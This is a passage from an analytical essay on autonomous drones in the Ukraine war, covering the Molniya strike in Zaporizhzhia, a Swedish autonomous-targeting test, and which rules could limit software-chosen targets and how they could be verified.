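An interceptor can also be a ground-attack weapon. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes the LITAVR as a drone for destroying aerial targets and striking ground targets. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New LITAVR Interceptor Drone Can Lock Onto Targets by Itself* presents ground strikes as a secondary use, to be carried out "if needed". The ministry does not say whether the terminal guidance works against ground targets.

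There is no obvious reason why an interceptor's guidance technology couldn't be used against targets other than drones, because steering towards an object in a camera picture doesn't depend on what the object is. Interceptors got the technology from other drones, according to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*. The target profile does change. As Kramer explains, developers can train recognition software on thousands of images of a river, a military truck or a person, and each becomes another category in the software.

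Good performance against drones does not easily carry over to attacks on people. A Shahed in the sky has a distinctive shape and little around it, but the Bumblebee V2 had trouble even with a drone in front of trees. Soldiers hide, and from above they may look like civilians. A thousand correct attacks on Shaheds would be no evidence that the same software could be trusted near a village.

An uncrewed target can also kill people on the ground when it falls. In August 2026, debris from Ukrainian drones killed six people and wounded 40 in a small town on Russia's Black Sea coast, according to the regional governor in PBS's *Russia blasts Zaporizhzhia with glide bombs while Ukrainian drones kill 9* (2026). The word "debris" does not establish whether Russian air defences had hit the drones first. If they had, the interceptions harmed people even though nobody was aboard the targets.

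### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy.

Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that its software then chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. In this and other Molniyas that struck the city, investigators found small Nvidia Jetson Orin computers and no antennas. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's summary of the Times report, *NYT* (2026). The computer was not encrypted, and officials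 say it held terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of target the drone would recognise and attack.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Nvidia identified the computers from the Times's photographs, but those computers came from two drones other than the one that killed the three people. Meduza points out that the wreckage of that drone does not appear in the article.

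DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) concedes that a missing antenna proves little, since a drone can fly to programmed coordinates on a conventional autopilot. It argues that such a drone would have no use for a Jetson computer, but a Molniya might carry one only to navigate. DroneXL itself describes another Russian drone, the V2U, which used a Jetson to compare its camera picture with stored terrain when satellite navigation failed. The code is therefore the crucial evidence, and so far the public has only the officials' description of it. Even the full code would show what the drone could attack, but it wouldn't prove what the drone had selected when it hit the wall.

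Kateryna Bondar of CSIS told the Times that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, and that the Nvidia module is "the best proof" of Russia's experiments with autonomous AI. There is other evidence of the experiments. Serhii Beskrestnov, then a defence ministry adviser, had reported a Molniya with a camera, a computer and no antenna three days before the strike, and Ukraine says the tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May. This drone was probably choosing its own target, but the evidence for that comes from investigators on one side of the war.

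If the investigators are right, the software was searching for propane tanks, and the three people died because of a navigation error that a human pilot might also have made. Nobody claims that the software chose them. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute calls the drone "a preprogrammed tool" trained in virtual reality to track specific objects, which is more accurate than calling it a robot that decided to kill.

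The people who programmed the drone had already made the worst decision by choosing to attack a petrol station. Russian drones hit petrol stations in the city 54 times in 24 days that July, killing four people, according to the acting mayor, quoted by DroneXL from CNN. A petrol station is a civilian object unless the army is using it, and attacking one is unlawful whether a person or a program chooses which fuel tank to hit. The drone's autonomy still mattered, because nobody could have called it off on seeing people by the wall.

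### A target inside a human-drawn area

A Swedish test gave software a similar freedom under much tighter supervision. In January 2026 a small drone flew over a test range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The drone relied on a map that people had drawn, according to *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026) reports that people also set limits on the mission and started it. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but never intervened.

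The software came from the Swedish company Scaleout. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) names a different aircraft, so it may describe another flight from the same demonstration. In that account, the drone searched for three kinds of military vehicle and scored each one it found by criteria that people could set for the mission. If a higher-scoring target came into view, the drone could switch to it without human approval.

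So people decided where the drone could search, what it could look for and what it should prefer, and the software decided which vehicle to hit. Whether that division is acceptable depends on what else is in the area. The organisers of a test know about every vehicle on the range, but someone drawing the same boundary around a village would have no way of knowing whether it contained a tractor or an ambulance. If airspace really is closed, using an interceptor there is more like the test.

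The published accounts describe a successful attack on a valid target, but the more important test would be whether the drone does not attack when every vehicle in its area is civilian. The standby pilot would also be hard to reproduce in war, because jamming, one of the main reasons for wanting such a drone, could interrupt the pilot's link to it.

The vehicle on the range was a demonstration target. In combat it would have a crew, and an attack on it would kill them. An attack on an "object" can therefore kill people, and the moral case for autonomous interception depends more narrowly on the target being uncrewed.

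### Would attacks on people follow?

In *The AI drone that killed on its own* (2026), Steve Staples, a Canadian peace campaigner, warns that the Molniya's software was trained on infrastructure but nothing stops the next drone's software from being trained on people. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, Smith likewise argues that the gap between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons is narrower than most policymakers have wanted to admit.

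Both are right about the technology. But acceptance of autonomous attacks on drones would extend to attacks on people only if the reasons for it also applied to people, and that depends on which reasons a government gives. The argument that nobody is aboard applies only to uncrewed targets. Fedorov's argument that machines save soldiers' lives applies just as well to storming a trench. So does an argument Kramer reports from some experts, who think future weapons should be required to have AI because it can check a target before striking, while an artillery shell hits whatever is there. A government that justifies autonomous interceptors with these broader arguments will find it harder to refuse autonomous attacks on people.

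Habit could have the same effect even if nobody makes the argument. Most of the soldiers on the P1-SUN course had just trained on FPV drones, so the same people may fly against both kinds of target. A crew that has let software finish hundreds of attacks on Shaheds might see little reason to check more carefully when the target is a truck. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

The order of events so far does not fit very well with the fear that autonomy in interceptors will lead to autonomy in weapons used against people. Kokhanovskyy says that in 2024 ten quadcopters with no link to an operator attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut, and that drones sent afterwards to inspect the area found that they had hit about two soldiers and a truck. His statements are the only evidence for this, according to UNITED24 Media, and Small Wars Journal reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the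 test. If the account is true, the attack on people came before the interceptor battery that Kokhanovskyy is building now. Meduza reports that Fedorov has said Ukraine is also testing systems in occupied Crimea that select their own targets, though no deaths from those attacks are known. Russia tried self-targeting on the V2U and then the Molniya, neither of which is an interceptor. Refusing autonomy to interceptors would not have prevented any of these cases.

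Automated ship defence has a much longer record. Navies have had the Phalanx gun, which has an automatic mode, since 1980, and no navy is known to have since let its guns select people as targets without an operator. Around 1999 the US Navy extended the Phalanx to small boats and helicopters, which carry people, and added a thermal camera so that operators could identify these targets before firing. The navy thus gave operators more to do as the targets came to include crewed craft, contrary to the slippery-slope argument.

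That record is less reassuring for drones than it sounds, because the Phalanx's physical limits contributed to it. The Phalanx weighs about six tonnes, sits on a ship and can fire only at what comes within its short range. A LITAVR can fly 40 km to its target, and its crew can direct it at a target on the ground at any time.

Israel's Harpy is a worse precedent because the radars it attacks usually have crews. It has been in service since the 1990s and can find and attack radars whose positions nobody knew at launch, according to InternetUA. Armed forces therefore accepted autonomous attacks that could kill people three decades ago, and describing the target as a radar probably made those attacks easier to accept.

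### Which rule would hold the line?

The Red Cross proposes banning the targeting of people and limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. A government could also adopt a narrower rule that lets software choose only uncrewed aircraft in flight. The table shows what each rule would allow on its own.

| Target that the software chooses | Ban on targeting people | Only objects military by nature | Only uncrewed aircraft in flight |
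|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Shop-bought quadcopter | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Armoured vehicle with a crew | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Propane tanks at a petrol station | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Soldier on foot | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A ban on targeting people would not have covered the Zaporizhzhia strike, because the software was apparently looking for tanks. Restricting targets to military objects would have covered it, but would still permit attacks on vehicles full of soldiers. Only the last rule matches the argument that nobody is aboard the target. That rule should also require closed airspace, because the quadcopter might be civilian and the software might mistake a light aircraft for a drone.

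Ukrainians may reasonably ask why they should accept such a limit while Russia tests Molniyas on their petrol stations. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, told the Times that machines deciding to strike are "a risk for the whole world". A rule for uncrewed aircraft would at least leave his crews free to use autonomous interceptors against Molniyas. They may well need them, because a drone without a radio link has to be shot down or physically blocked. Ukraine would give up copying the Molniya, a real military sacrifice, but would keep autonomous interceptors, its best defence against it.

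### Can anyone check the software?

A rule about target profiles is hard to verify because an inspector would need continuing access to the software. Scaleout advertises that its customers can send updated recognition models to single drones or whole swarms without manual intervention, so a single inspection would cover only the version installed that day.

Software limits are still useful to a government that wants to obey its own rule. It can program drones to reject any target profile that a central office has not approved, record every change, and let outsiders test each version. These measures guard against accidents and units that improvise under pressure. They do not stop a government that changes its mind, because the central office can approve a new profile.

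They also can't stop someone who writes software without the limit. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that AI models have become useful to people who want to misuse them to develop conventional weapons. The company has also described six cases of people using its model Claude to write weapons software, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In one, DroneXL reports, Russian freelancers worked on a swarm of attack drones that would pick targets, including people, with no human veto. Weapons software is harder to get working than to write, and a rocket that another of the six groups test-fired appears to have failed. But a ban that depended on the software being hard to write would not last long.

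Controlling the computers is no easier. Nvidia doesn't sell the Jetson in Russia, but resellers widely offer it for a few hundred dollars. Physical limits on the aircraft are more promising because an inspector can see them. An interceptor that catches drones in a net is a poor weapon against a truck or a trench, and a software update cannot change that. But a net may also be a poor weapon against a Shahed flying at 200 km/h.

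Otherwise, enforcement would depend on examining drones after they attack. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could do this because some Molniyas failed to explode and Russia had left the computer unencrypted. An army with something to hide would probably encrypt its drones' computers.
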